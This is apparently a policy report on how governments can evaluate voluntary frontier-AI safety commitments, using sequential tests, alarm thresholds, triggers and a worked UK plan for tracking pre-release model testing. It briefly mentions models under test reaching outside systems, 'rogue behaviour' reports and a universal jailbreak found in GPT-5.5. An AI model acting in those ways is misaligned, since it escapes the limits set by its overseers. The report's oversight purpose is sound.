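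Sequential tests are designed for repeated looks at the data. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) during the Second World War for inspecting munitions. The evaluator states two hypotheses, updates the ratio of the data's probability under one to its probability under the other as data arrive, and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit.

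The promise to let an outside body test each model before release can serve as an example, again with invented numbers. Suppose signatories skip the test for 5 per cent of releases in a good regime and 30 per cent in a bad one. Each skipped test then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each completed test by 0.70/0.95 = 0.74. If the evaluator accepts a 5 per cent chance of condemning a good regime and a 10 per cent chance of clearing a bad one, Wald's limits for the ratio are 0.90/0.05 = 18 and 0.10/0.95 = 0.105.

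If two tests are skipped among the first four releases, the ratio rises above 18 and the evaluator can report a failure at once. If eight tests in a row are completed, it falls below 0.105 and the evaluator can report that this promise is being kept. A statistical test with the same error rates but a sample size fixed in advance would need 16 releases.

The result of this test applies only to the period it covers, and companies may start skipping their tests a month later. To monitor continuously, evaluators can use the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. CUSUM keeps a running total of how far an indicator has risen above an allowance. The total never falls below zero, so a good year cannot hide a bad quarter that follows it.

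### One indicator over seven quarters

Suppose the indicator is the number of times per quarter that a model under test reaches an outside system. The evaluator considers two a quarter normal for a young industry and four a quarter unacceptable. The allowance lies between them, at three. Each quarter the evaluator adds the new count to the tally, subtracts three, and resets the tally to zero if it has gone negative. The counts are invented, and the true rate doubles from two to four at the start of the fourth quarter:

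| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Tally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If the evaluator raises the alarm when the tally reaches three, the alarm comes at the end of the sixth quarter, nine months after the change. With an alarm level of one, it would have come six months earlier. But a level that low also causes false alarms, because a quarter with four incidents is not very unusual when the true average is two.

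The table gives the averages for four alarm levels, calculated on the assumption that incidents occur independently of one another:

| Alarm when the tally reaches | Average time between false alarms, if the rate stays at 2 | Average delay in detecting a rise to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 years | 5 months |
| 2 | 4.1 years | 7 months |
| 3 | 9.4 years | 10 months |
| 4 | 21 years | 13 months |

No setting removes both kinds of error. Raising the alarm level from two to three more than doubles the time between false alarms but delays detection by nearly three months. In the 33-month plan, ministers have to know of a failure by month nine, so an alarm level of three would on average be too slow even if the regime were failing from its first day. A level of two would usually be in time. Whether a false alarm every four years is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

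A smaller deterioration takes much longer to detect. If the rate rises from two to three, rather than to four, the average delay at an alarm level of two is about 14 months. An evaluator should state the smallest rise the test can detect within the lead time, so that ministers do not take the lack of an alarm as evidence that nothing has changed.

### More reports or better reporting

The tally is reliable only if companies look for incidents and report them as thoroughly in one quarter as in the next. Suppose 50 incidents happen each year, and companies report 60 per cent of them in the first year and 90 per cent in the second. The count rises by half, from 30 to 45, though nothing has become more dangerous. Something like this may already be happening, since the Super Intelligence Force told companies in October 2026 to report rogue behaviour immediately. Evaluators should mark the dates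 of such changes on the chart and start a new tally from each.

Public databases have a similar weakness. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems (2026)* notes that they overrepresent highly visible events. The totals also depend on who collects the incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice (2026)* assembled 1,331 incidents involving AI and children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from a collection called AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The researchers had removed duplicates, so the split may partly reflect which copy they kept. Even so, an evaluator who switched sources midway could mistake the difference between sources for a large trend in incidents.

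Two independent lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. Suppose companies report 20 incidents in a year, and victims, outside testers and journalists find 15, ten of which the companies also reported. The companies reported two thirds of the incidents that outsiders found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the true total is 30, and five are on neither list because only the companies know about them or no one does. The estimate is likely to be too low, because conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists and less noticeable ones on neither.

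### Too many tests, too few companies

A government that tests many indicators will find something alarming by chance. For its 2024 report, the NRC tested nine groups of precursors for a trend. One group, at boiling-water reactors, showed a statistically significant trend, but only just. If none of the groups had a real trend and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 37 per cent. The groups overlap, so the true figure is somewhat different. The problem is bigger with AI. An evaluator tracking six indicators for each of six companies should expect, at the 5 per cent level, about two false alarms from the 36 tests it runs each quarter.

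Stricter tests reduce false alarms but are more likely to miss real trouble. In the same NRC report, failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors in three years, equal to the worst such period in the programme's history, but the ten-year trend was not significant. The NRC mentions the increase, yet concludes from the lack of significant upward trends that its oversight remains effective. That inference is weak, because a test with little data can easily miss a real increase. Evaluators of an AI regime should name one or two main indicators in advance and apply strict tests only to those. If another indicator gives an odd result, they should ask the company about it but not count it as a finding.

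With six signatories, comparisons between companies have almost no statistical power. Suppose that in a given year 40 per cent of companies outside a regime have a serious breach and that the regime halves this to 20 per cent. An evaluator comparing the six signatories with six similar outsiders would have a 6 per cent chance of getting a statistically significant result. Even if the regime cut the share from 80 per cent to 20 per cent, the chance would be only 56 per cent. As with the 33/50 programme, a finding of "no significant difference" would not show that the regime had no effect.

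Counting releases instead of companies gives a larger sample, but a company's releases resemble one another because the same managers make the decisions. If six companies release five models each, and results within a company have a correlation of 0.5, the 30 releases carry about as much information as ten independent ones.

### Records that go out of date

The rule of three assumes that every release has the same chance of causing serious harm. Frontier models change every few months, so that chance keeps changing too. GPT-6 Astra reliably succeeded on Zero Energy, a simulated network on which the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed, so the older model's record did not predict how the newer one would do.

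A clean record can be badly misleading when the risk is growing. Suppose the chance of serious harm is 0.5 per cent for each of the first eight releases and doubles after every eight. After 40 releases, there is a 28 per cent chance that nothing serious has happened. An evaluator with that record would calculate an upper bound of 7.5 per cent on the risk per release, but the next release would carry a risk of 16 per cent.

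Evaluators could count only recent releases, but such a short record proves little. If six of the 40 releases came out in the last half-year, the upper bound for the current generation is 39 per cent. Kalra and Paddock faced a milder version of this problem because human driving was also getting safer, with deaths falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They recommended that regulators schedule regular safety reviews and change the rules as they learned more. For frontier AI, the evaluator should start a new count with each large jump in capability and rely mainly on tests of the new model itself while that count is small.

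## Fixing in advance what each result leads to

An alarm from a statistical test improves public safety only if somebody acts on it. A government can commit itself to act by setting a trigger, a result fixed in advance that obliges a named body to take a specified action. David Calcutt's review of press self-regulation had almost everything else, including a written alternative to self-regulation, but nothing obliged ministers to adopt it, and they did not.

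Triggers for action are easier to agree on before the results exist, because nobody yet knows whom they will hurt. Once the results are in, each party knows which interpretation suits it. Ministers who have praised the regime would have to admit a mistake in order to act, whereas they would not have to announce a decision to do nothing. A company that expects to keep its promises has little to lose from a strict threshold, so strong resistance to one is some evidence that the company doubts it will keep them.

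### The five parts of a trigger

A trigger needs a measure, a threshold, a date, a named decision-maker and a default action that takes effect if that person does nothing. The table applies these five elements to the outside audits that signatories of the White House accord promised.

| Part | Too vague to work | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Progress on external audits | Number of the six signatories whose auditor has delivered a signed report |
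| Threshold | Unsatisfactory | Fewer than five |
| Date | In due course | 30 June 2027 |
| Decision-maker | The administration | The Commerce Secretary, who has until 31 July to extend the deadline and publish the reasons |
| Default action | Consider further steps | On 1 August the evaluator names the companies without a report, and the government's testing centre starts its own tests of their released models |

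The default has to take effect without any action by the decision-maker. If the default is that "the Secretary will send Congress a bill", the Secretary can cancel it by doing nothing. The default in the example avoids this problem because the evaluator and the testing centre already have their instructions. A stronger default, such as a legal duty to be audited, requires Congress to pass a statute beforehand.

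The government also has to be willing to accept the default. In 2011 the US Congress wrote automatic spending cuts into law, expecting them to be so unpopular that a committee of its members would agree on something better. The committee failed to agree, and the cuts began in March 2013. Congress then loosened them several times. So a threat that nobody wants to carry out may do harm when it takes effect, or the legislature may withdraw it.

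### Interim targets for cars and sugar

In July 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008, down from 185 in 1995. It also accepted an interim range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. The Commission said it would propose a law if the carmakers missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it.

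ACEA's members reached 163 grams in 2003, slightly better than the interim target range. But steady progress from 185 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008 would have brought them to about 157 by 2003, so the industry could meet its interim target and still be well behind. The average had fallen by 2.75 grams a year and now had to fall by 4.6 a year to reach 140 by 2008. It never came close to that pace, and in 2008 the average new car sold in the EU emitted about 154 grams.

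The Commission concluded in February 2007 that the agreement would fail and proposed a regulation that December. The EU adopted it in April 2009, with a limit of 130 grams, fines for manufacturers that exceeded it and a phase-in from 2012 to 2015. The limit began to apply almost five years after the Commission reached its conclusion.

The carmakers had a fair reason for wanting a lenient interim target, since a new model takes years to design and the emissions cuts come late. If larger cuts were coming, they could have shown the Commission, in confidence, the emissions of the models they planned to launch by 2008. A government that sets an interim target allowing slow early progress should ask for evidence that faster progress is coming.

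England's sugar reduction programme had a better interim target. In 2016 the government asked food companies to cut the sugar in the products that contribute most to children's intake by 20 per cent by 2020, and by 5 per cent in the first year. The first-year figure is what a steady path to 20 per cent over four years requires. Public Health England, the agency in charge, reported these results for food sold in shops:

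| Period | Fall in average sugar content | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2017 | 2% | 5% |
| 2015 to 2018 | 2.9% | None |
| 2015 to 2019 | 3.0% | None |
| 2015 to 2020 | 3.5% | 20% |

The last row appeared in December 2022, after the agency had closed and almost two years after the programme ended. The miss had been public since May 2018. Ministers had promised to take other measures if progress by 2020 was insufficient, but they had not said which measures, who would judge or what would count as insufficient. They did not make the 20 per cent target binding, but they later restricted how shops could promote unhealthy food, and the first limits on where shops could display it began in October 2022.

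Ministers announced a separate levy on soft drinks in 2016, and it took effect in April 2018. It charged manufacturers more for sugary drinks, and the average sugar content of the drinks it covered fell by about 44 per cent between 2015 and 2019. Sweeteners can replace sugar much more easily in a drink than in a biscuit, so the comparison exaggerates what a levy on food would have done. But sugar in breakfast cereals and yogurts fell by 13 to 15 per cent under the voluntary programme, so technical limits do not fully explain the programme's overall result.

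The carmakers faced a believable consequence, but their interim threshold was too easy, while the food companies had a sensible threshold but no definite consequence. An AI regime needs a sensible threshold and a definite, believable consequence. The evaluator can check the threshold on the first day by calculating how fast a company that only just met it would then have to progress to reach the final target.

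### Britain's conditions for an AI law

In its February 2024 response to comments on the AI white paper, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it would consider legislating to impose binding measures on AI if several conditions were all met. The table compares these conditions with what was known by December 2026.

| Condition | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existing precautions are no longer adequate | A Commons committee has listed ten gaps in them |
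| Ministers have found a targeted measure that would reduce the risk | Candidates exist, including a duty to submit models for testing |
| Ministers are not confident that all relevant parties will carry out voluntary measures | Six of the 20 Seoul signatories had published nothing resembling a safety framework by December 2025 |
| Existing legal powers cannot deal with the risk | The committee found no statutory power to obtain a model or to halt its deployment |
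| A law would cut risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition | The business secretary argues that it would not |

These five conditions don't work as triggers, though they are reasonable things to consider before passing a law. None has a number or a date. No official has to check them, and nothing happens if nobody does. The government decides whether they are met, and it can say at any time that it remains sufficiently confident. Even if all five held, ministers had promised only to consider legislation.

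Taken literally, the third condition would be met if a single important developer ignored its promises, so it is stricter on companies than it looks. A government that wanted a trigger could have listed the relevant parties and set a date for judging them.

Elsewhere in the response, the department came close to naming a measure when it warned that voluntary approaches would be much harder to govern if more firms began building highly capable systems. A count of developers whose models exceed a set score would have turned that warning into a trigger. The department also proposed thresholds based on computing power and test results, but to decide which models a future law would cover. It left "When should the government and regulators intervene?" on a list of questions for later work.

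### What ministers had done by December 2026

Ministers were more active in the second half of 2026 than at any time since the white paper, though mostly on cybersecurity. On 24 August they published amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026), the amendments would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier or to remove its equipment. Liz Lloyd, the cybersecurity minister, said the powers would let the government "act before a threat materialises".

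In September, some in Parliament pressed for something similar on AI. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that peers had asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He did not say when ministers would choose among them or what test they would use.

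Narayan was more specific on 12 October in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). He said the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and was considering how the cyber bill could help to identify and report near misses. He also said ministers had worked with the developers and the US government to keep the AI Security Institute's access to models before release.

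A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled a clause on AI, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says that where an energy company or data centre relied on an AI company's model, ministers could inspect that AI company anywhere in the world, require it to test its models and penalise it if it refused. Smith opposes the clause and objects that Parliament had little time to examine it, so her reading is probably the broadest.

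Then, on 6 December, business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test frontier models before release. His main reason, Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, was that a country that legislated alone might lose access to the best models. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

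So by early December Britain had no mechanism for acting on the conditions in the 2024 response. The October clause could provide one, but it set no conditions itself. Ministers could connect the two fairly easily by stating, in the regulations that follow the clause, which result from the institute, by which date, would bring the testing power into use.

### Making action the default

Flood planners have a method for working out in advance when they will need to make later decisions. Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and her colleagues published it in 2013 as dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners list the available measures and estimate the conditions under which each would stop meeting its goal, which they call its tipping point. They map the possible routes from one measure to the next, then schedule each decision early enough to build the next measure before the current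 one reaches its tipping point.

The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, applies similar reasoning to London's flood defences. Because nobody could predict the sea level, the agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, and reviews the plan at fixed intervals instead of committing itself to a new barrier. After the review it published in 2023, the agency moved the date for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier to 2050, 15 years earlier than previously planned. It plans to decide by 2040 what should happen to the barrier itself.

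The same calculation for AI shows how much a slow legislature costs. Suppose, for illustration, that voluntary testing stops being adequate once models can complete cyber tasks that take a human expert 100 hours. The trigger has to be low enough for the replacement to be ready when models reach 100 hours. It therefore depends on which of the AI Security Institute's two doubling times, eight months or 4.7, is right:

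trigger = 100 / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

| Time needed to replace the regime | Trigger if length doubles every 8 months | Trigger if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 27 months (new law) | 9.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 3 months (power already in law) | 77 hours | 64 hours |

With a 27-month lead time, the government has to start legislating when models can do only a small fraction of what worries it, and the two growth estimates give triggers that differ by a factor of five. The choice of estimate hardly matters with a three-month lead time, because the government can wait until the danger is close. A government that distrusts forecasts therefore has a strong reason to legislate for the power early.

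Such a standby power is a legal power passed in advance and left unused until it is needed. Britain used one to introduce plain cigarette packets. Parliament passed the power in March 2014, ministers made the regulations a year later, and the rules applied from May 2016. The process took 26 months even with the power in place, because ministers still had to write the rules and give companies time to comply. An AI power that is meant to work within three months needs its regulations drafted in advance too.

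Standby powers can also go unused. After the Leveson inquiry, Parliament passed section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, which would have made most newspapers outside an approved regulator pay both sides' legal costs in many cases, even when they won. A minister had to bring the section into force. None did in the eleven years before Parliament repealed it in 2024, and newspapers could see that nobody intended to.

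The remedy is to change what happens if nobody acts. A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless somebody renews it. Britain's Coronavirus Act, for example, set most of its temporary powers to expire after two years. Putting a sunset clause alone on a voluntary regime would be a mistake, because its expiry would leave no protection. But Parliament could pass a testing duty that takes effect on, say, 1 January 2028 unless both Houses vote to postpone it after reading an evaluation. Ministers who thought the voluntary regime was working would then have to make that case in public.

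Licensing goes further by reversing the default, so that a company can't release a model until officials approve it. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require this approval for advanced models. When officials are overloaded, the resulting delay protects the public, but it also makes people who would benefit from the model wait.

### How sure a government has to be

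A government will never be certain that a regime is failing, so it needs to decide how much doubt to tolerate. Let q be the probability that the regime is failing, C the cost of intervening and B the harm that intervening would avert if the regime really is failing. The government pays C whether or not the intervention was necessary, but gains B only if it was. Intervening is worthwhile on average when

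q × B > C, or q > C/B

Suppose a testing law would cost £1.5 billion over five years, including companies' costs and the value of products that reach the public late. If the voluntary regime is failing, the law would lower the yearly chance of a £50 billion cyberattack by 1.5 percentage points. Over five years that averts expected harm of about 5 × 0.015 × £50 billion = £3.75 billion. The threshold is 1.5/3.75, or 40 per cent. Ministers should therefore act even if they think the regime is more likely to be working than not. All these figures are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them:

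| Assumption changed | Probability of failure needed to justify acting |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| The attack would cost £100 billion | 20% |
| The law would prevent only half as much | 80% |
| There is also a 10% chance that developers withdraw from the country, at a cost of £20 billion | 93% |

The last row shows Reynolds's argument in numbers. If the chance of losing access were above about 11 per cent, the law in this example would not be worth passing even if the regime were certainly failing. Reynolds and Byrne therefore disagree largely about how likely developers are to leave, and evidence can help to settle that. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US.

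Smith uses the figures to show how much regulation delays releases. The figures also show that Britain has delays without an AI law, and that almost nine in ten releases reach the EU on time despite one. The gap of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is a rough guide to the extra delay caused by the EU's AI rules, though other European laws probably account for some of it. Neither figure measures how a developer would respond if Britain legislated alone. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would give up less by leaving.

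Needless regulation can do harm that is easy to leave out of C. A model that arrives late may delay a medical discovery or leave hospitals without a tool for finding flaws in their own software. Rules can also favour the largest developers, which can best afford to comply, and legislatures rarely repeal a rule once companies have adapted to it. C should include these harms even when the numbers are rough. It should also include the harm from a poorly drafted law, which may be great if ministers legislate in a panic after a disaster.

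Smaller steps need much less certainty. Suppose drafting a bill costs £5 million and would bring the law into force a year sooner. In the example, that would avert £750 million of expected harm if the regime is failing, so drafting is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above 0.7 per cent. A sensible plan is to start drafting at the first faint sign of trouble, begin official testing at a stronger one, and impose binding duties at the strongest.

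Waiting is sometimes better than acting at once, but only if ministers will learn something that reduces their uncertainty. Suppose they put the probability that the regime is failing at 50 per cent, above their threshold for acting, but a three-month study would show for certain whether it is. Acting at once gives an expected net benefit of £0.38 billion. Waiting and then acting only if the regime is failing gives £1.03 billion, because it avoids the cost of a law in the half of cases where the regime is working. The advantage disappears if the study takes two years, and sooner if the danger is growing.

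The formula also shows which indicators deserve a trigger. Suppose the prior probability of failure is 30 per cent and the threshold for legislating is 40 per cent. An indicator that raises an alarm in 90 per cent of failing regimes and 20 per cent of sound ones moves the probability to 66 per cent if it raises an alarm and 5 per cent if it doesn't. An indicator that raises an alarm in 60 per cent of failing regimes and 40 per cent of sound ones moves it to only 39 or 22 per cent. The government shouldn't legislate on the second indicator alone, because neither result reaches the threshold.

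### Who decides that the threshold is crossed

The AI Security Institute knows most about whether British testing works, but it should not be the body that declares failure, because it needs the companies to keep giving it access. According to Constantin, citing the Guardian, officials fear that the institute could lose early access to American tools if a new regulator is created. Such an official has a reason to describe a company's refusal as a scheduling problem. The institute can supply the facts, and somebody who needs nothing from the companies can compare them with the threshold.

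In Britain the National Audit Office is a plausible candidate to do the evaluation. It examines government spending for Parliament, which also approves its budget, and it can already read the institute's files without asking a developer. However, it has no right to enter an AI company and would have to hire technical experts. A university team could also do the work, provided its contract covers the whole evaluation. If a department pays for one year at a time, it can stop an awkward evaluation by not renewing the contract.

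The evaluator also needs a publication date that ministers cannot move and the right to publish without their approval. It can put material that would help attackers into a confidential annex for a few members of Parliament and state publicly how much it removed.

Ministers then have to answer. By convention the government replies to parliamentary committees within two months, so its answer to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which on 14 September called for an AI bill and a new regulator, was due in mid-November. The Climate Change Act 2008 sets firmer deadlines. The Climate Change Committee, an independent advisory body, must report on progress by 30 June each year, and the government must respond by 15 October. Three and a half months would be too long for frontier AI, where 30 days is more reasonable. Because a reply can still be a polite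 refusal, the duty to answer can supplement a default action but can't replace it.

### Gaming and walking out

Companies have more reason to manipulate a number once a law depends on it. Under the European car regulation, average emissions in the official test fell quickly, and manufacturers met the 130-gram limit two years early. But much of this apparent progress came from exploiting the test. Researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation found that the gap between official and real fuel use grew from about 9 per cent in 2001 to about 42 per cent in 2015.

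Independent measurement and unannounced checks would help stop companies from gaming a threshold. Ministers should also be free to act before a threshold is crossed if they see a danger the measure misses, but should have to publish their reasons if they do nothing after it is crossed. A company would then gain much less from gaming the number, because staying just inside the threshold would not guarantee that it is left alone.

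The other worry is that companies will refuse to sign, or will promise less, if their promises can be used to justify a law. This would be a serious problem if the consequence fell only on signatories. A testing duty should therefore apply to every developer above a set capability, so that companies cannot avoid it by leaving the regime, and a leading developer's departure can itself be a trigger. If the thresholds are based on risk, such as the number of frontier models that nobody outside the company has tested, companies also gain nothing by making easy promises.

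Drafting cannot stop a foreign developer from leaving the country. A government worried about this could agree the same triggers with other countries, since a developer can more easily leave Britain than leave Britain, the EU and Canada together. It could also begin with defaults that companies can hardly object to, such as publishing which of them refused a test. Some may still refuse to sign, but if they refuse in the first month, the government has eight more months to prepare a law than if they sign and break their promise in the ninth.

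## A worked evaluation plan for voluntary model testing in the UK

The AI Security Institute's access to unreleased models is the easiest part of the British regime to evaluate, because it depends on a few companies and leaves dated records. It has already failed once, for several weeks in the autumn of 2026.

### How access works in December 2026

The institute still has no legal power to obtain a model. The former science department's annual report (DSIT, 2026) records access agreements with "the major frontier developers" but does not list them. On 8 July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute their recent core models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced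 testing* reports that Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to testing by the institute and its American counterpart.

At its best the arrangement works fast. In April the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Other cases that year went less well:

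| Date in 2026 | Model | What the institute could do |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Tested it, but could not verify the final safeguards |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Tested it before release |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Nothing before release |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Reportedly nothing before release |
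| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Tested it from 10 to 13 November |

The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the institute did not see before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The 22 September entry is less certain because it rests on a Politico report that neither company had confirmed when Kelly relayed it in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (2026).

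The American government caused at least part of the September gap. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. An official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, although GPT-6 Astra had reached the British testers a few weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that Washington had dropped the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. It was longer for Anthropic, which had released Mythos 5.1 40 days before the reversal.

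The institute could again lose access to a model without any company changing its mind. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the US executive order of June 2026 provides for the US government to preview certain models before any other trusted partner. In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Stan (2026) reports that Narayan said he was "very confident" of continued access but would not promise that it was permanent. An evaluator therefore has to record who caused each gap in access.

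Official figures would not have revealed the September gap. Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 models, and the science department (DSIT) gave the same figure the following July. DSIT had one indicator for its aim of "technology you can trust", the share of adults who had recently come across potentially harmful content online. That share would stay the same if the institute lost access to every model. The department's ten principal risks did not include loss of access. When an MP asked in January which companies' latest models the institute had seen, Narayan answered that the government does not give a running commentary on testing. Even the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting.

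### The question, the deadline and the chain

The plan is to check whether the institute has access to every frontier model before release, for long enough to find serious dangers, and whether companies act on what it finds. It does not cover what the companies would have done without the arrangement.

As in the earlier example with a 27-month lead time, the evaluator starts on 1 January 2027 and ministers need an answer by 30 September. The evaluator reports within 14 days of the end of each quarter. The institute tells the evaluator about any refusal of access the same day, because the quarterly report would be too late.

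The arrangement protects the public only if five things happen:

1. Every leading developer gives the institute its frontier models before release.
2. The testers have enough time and computing power to find serious dangers.
3. The company repairs what they find, or delays the release.
4. The version that customers get is the version the institute tested.
5. Fewer dangerous flaws reach the public.

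### Six indicators

| Indicator | Link | Baseline | Source | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier releases the institute did not test beforehand | 1 | One reported in early September 2026, three more on 22 September | Evaluator's own list of releases, checked against the institute's log | Two in a quarter |
| Leading developers that refuse or withdraw access | 1 | None known to have left; five have agreed to testing | Access agreements and refusals | One |
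| Testing days granted, as a share of days requested | 2 | Unpublished; calculate from the 2026 log | Institute's log | Below 75% |
| Serious findings with no written answer at release | 3 | Unpublished; calculate from the 2026 log | Institute's log and companies' replies | One |
| Tested releases whose final safeguards the institute also tested | 4 | One known miss, GPT-5.5 | Institute's log | Fewer than half in a quarter |
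| Serious flaws that emerge within 90 days of release | 5 | Unpublished; assume two a quarter until the 2026 records are checked | Institute, outside researchers and the evaluator's repeat tests | Tally of two, with an allowance of three a quarter |

A frontier release is any model that anyone outside the company can use and that scores above a set level on a test the company does not run. The plan measures untested models as a share of these releases, rather than of the institute's requests, because the institute might choose to test less. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, for example, want it to take on more work beyond pre-release testing.

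A testing day counts only if the testers have full access and as much use of the model as they asked for. Otherwise, a company could grant ten days but allow too few runs to find anything. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the institute warned in July that lower-budget tests can understate what a model can do.

The definition of a serious flaw also has to be narrow, because AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. In this plan, a serious flaw is either a universal jailbreak that unlocks help with cyber or biological attacks, or a dangerous ability that the company had said the model lacked.

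The alarm levels are judgements, but the evaluator can check some of them. If 5 per cent of releases go untested in a healthy regime, a quarter with eight releases has a 6 per cent chance of reaching the alarm level of two misses, which means a false alarm about one year in five. If 30 per cent go untested, the alarm goes off in 74 per cent of such quarters. The evaluator can also check the alarm against the 2026 record. If the press reports are right, four frontier models went untested in the third quarter, twice the alarm level. But the evaluator's quarterly report would not have been due until 14 October, after Washington had dropped its request, so the alarm could have come too late to help close the gap.

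### What companies have to supply

| Request to each company | Fallback if it refuses |
|---|---|
| Three weeks' notice of each frontier release | The evaluator watches for releases and counts a model as untested unless the institute's log shows a test |
| Consent for the evaluator to read the institute's log of its tests | The institute supplies totals without names, and the evaluator publishes the refusal |
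| A description of the final version, including its safeguards, tools and permissions | The institute buys access on release day and compares that version with the one it tested |
| A written answer to each serious finding before release | The finding counts as unanswered |

The description should include the model's tools and permissions, because a model that can only chat may be much less dangerous than the same model with network access and passwords.

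The companies' consent to let the evaluator read the log matters most. The institute probably promised them confidentiality in its agreements, and an evaluator who learns this in July will have lost half a year. The department should therefore get their consent before January, while they want to show that voluntary testing works.

### What each alarm leads to

| Alarm | Who decides, and how soon | Default if they do nothing |
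|---|---|---|
| Two untested releases | AI minister, 14 days | The evaluator names the models and whoever caused each gap |
| A developer refuses or withdraws | Business secretary, 14 days | The evaluator names the developer, and the institute tests its released models |
| Testing time below 75% | Institute's director, 14 days | The evaluator publishes each company's figure |
| Unanswered serious finding | Company's chief executive, 7 days | The institute discloses that the finding exists, without details that would help attackers |
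| Final safeguards mostly untested | Institute's director, 14 days | The institute tests the released versions and publishes whether the safeguards held |
| Too many flaws after release | Head of the National Cyber Security Centre, 7 days | The centre warns hospitals, energy companies and other likely targets |

A single alarm leads to publicity, questions and extra tests, and alarms on two different links within six months lead to a legal duty. If Parliament passes the AI clause that ministers added to the cyber bill in October 2026, and the clause is as broad as its critics say, ministers could use it to make testing regulations in the spring. They would take effect 90 days after the evaluator certifies two alarms, unless both Houses vote to postpone them. Without the clause, the certificate would lead to a bill in Parliament, and the full 27 months would apply.

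Gaps caused by a foreign government would not count towards the duty. If British law ordered Anthropic to hand over a model and Washington told it not to, the company would have to choose which government to disobey. Ministers have to resolve such gaps with the other government, as Narayan did in October.

### Staff and cost

The evaluator should work outside both the department and the institute, at the National Audit Office or a university. It can't be a firm that the institute pays, which rules out any winner of the contract advertised in Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. These costs are rough estimates:

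| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| A lead evaluator, two experienced model testers, an analyst and a half-time lawyer, at £130,000 a post | £585,000 |
| One post inside the institute to keep the log | £130,000 |
| Access to models and computing for repeat tests | £250,000 |
| Expert panel and publication | £75,000 |
| Total | £1,040,000 |

The total, most of which is for staff, is about 1.6 per cent of the £66 million a year that AISI gives as its funding. A median successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on the institute's hardest network cost $168, so a hundred repeat runs would cost less than $17,000. The two tester posts will be the hardest to fill, because the institute and the companies are recruiting the same people.

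### A year in which the regime holds

The data in both simulated years are invented. Five developers take part and together release eight frontier models a quarter. In the first simulation, the arrangement works throughout 2027.

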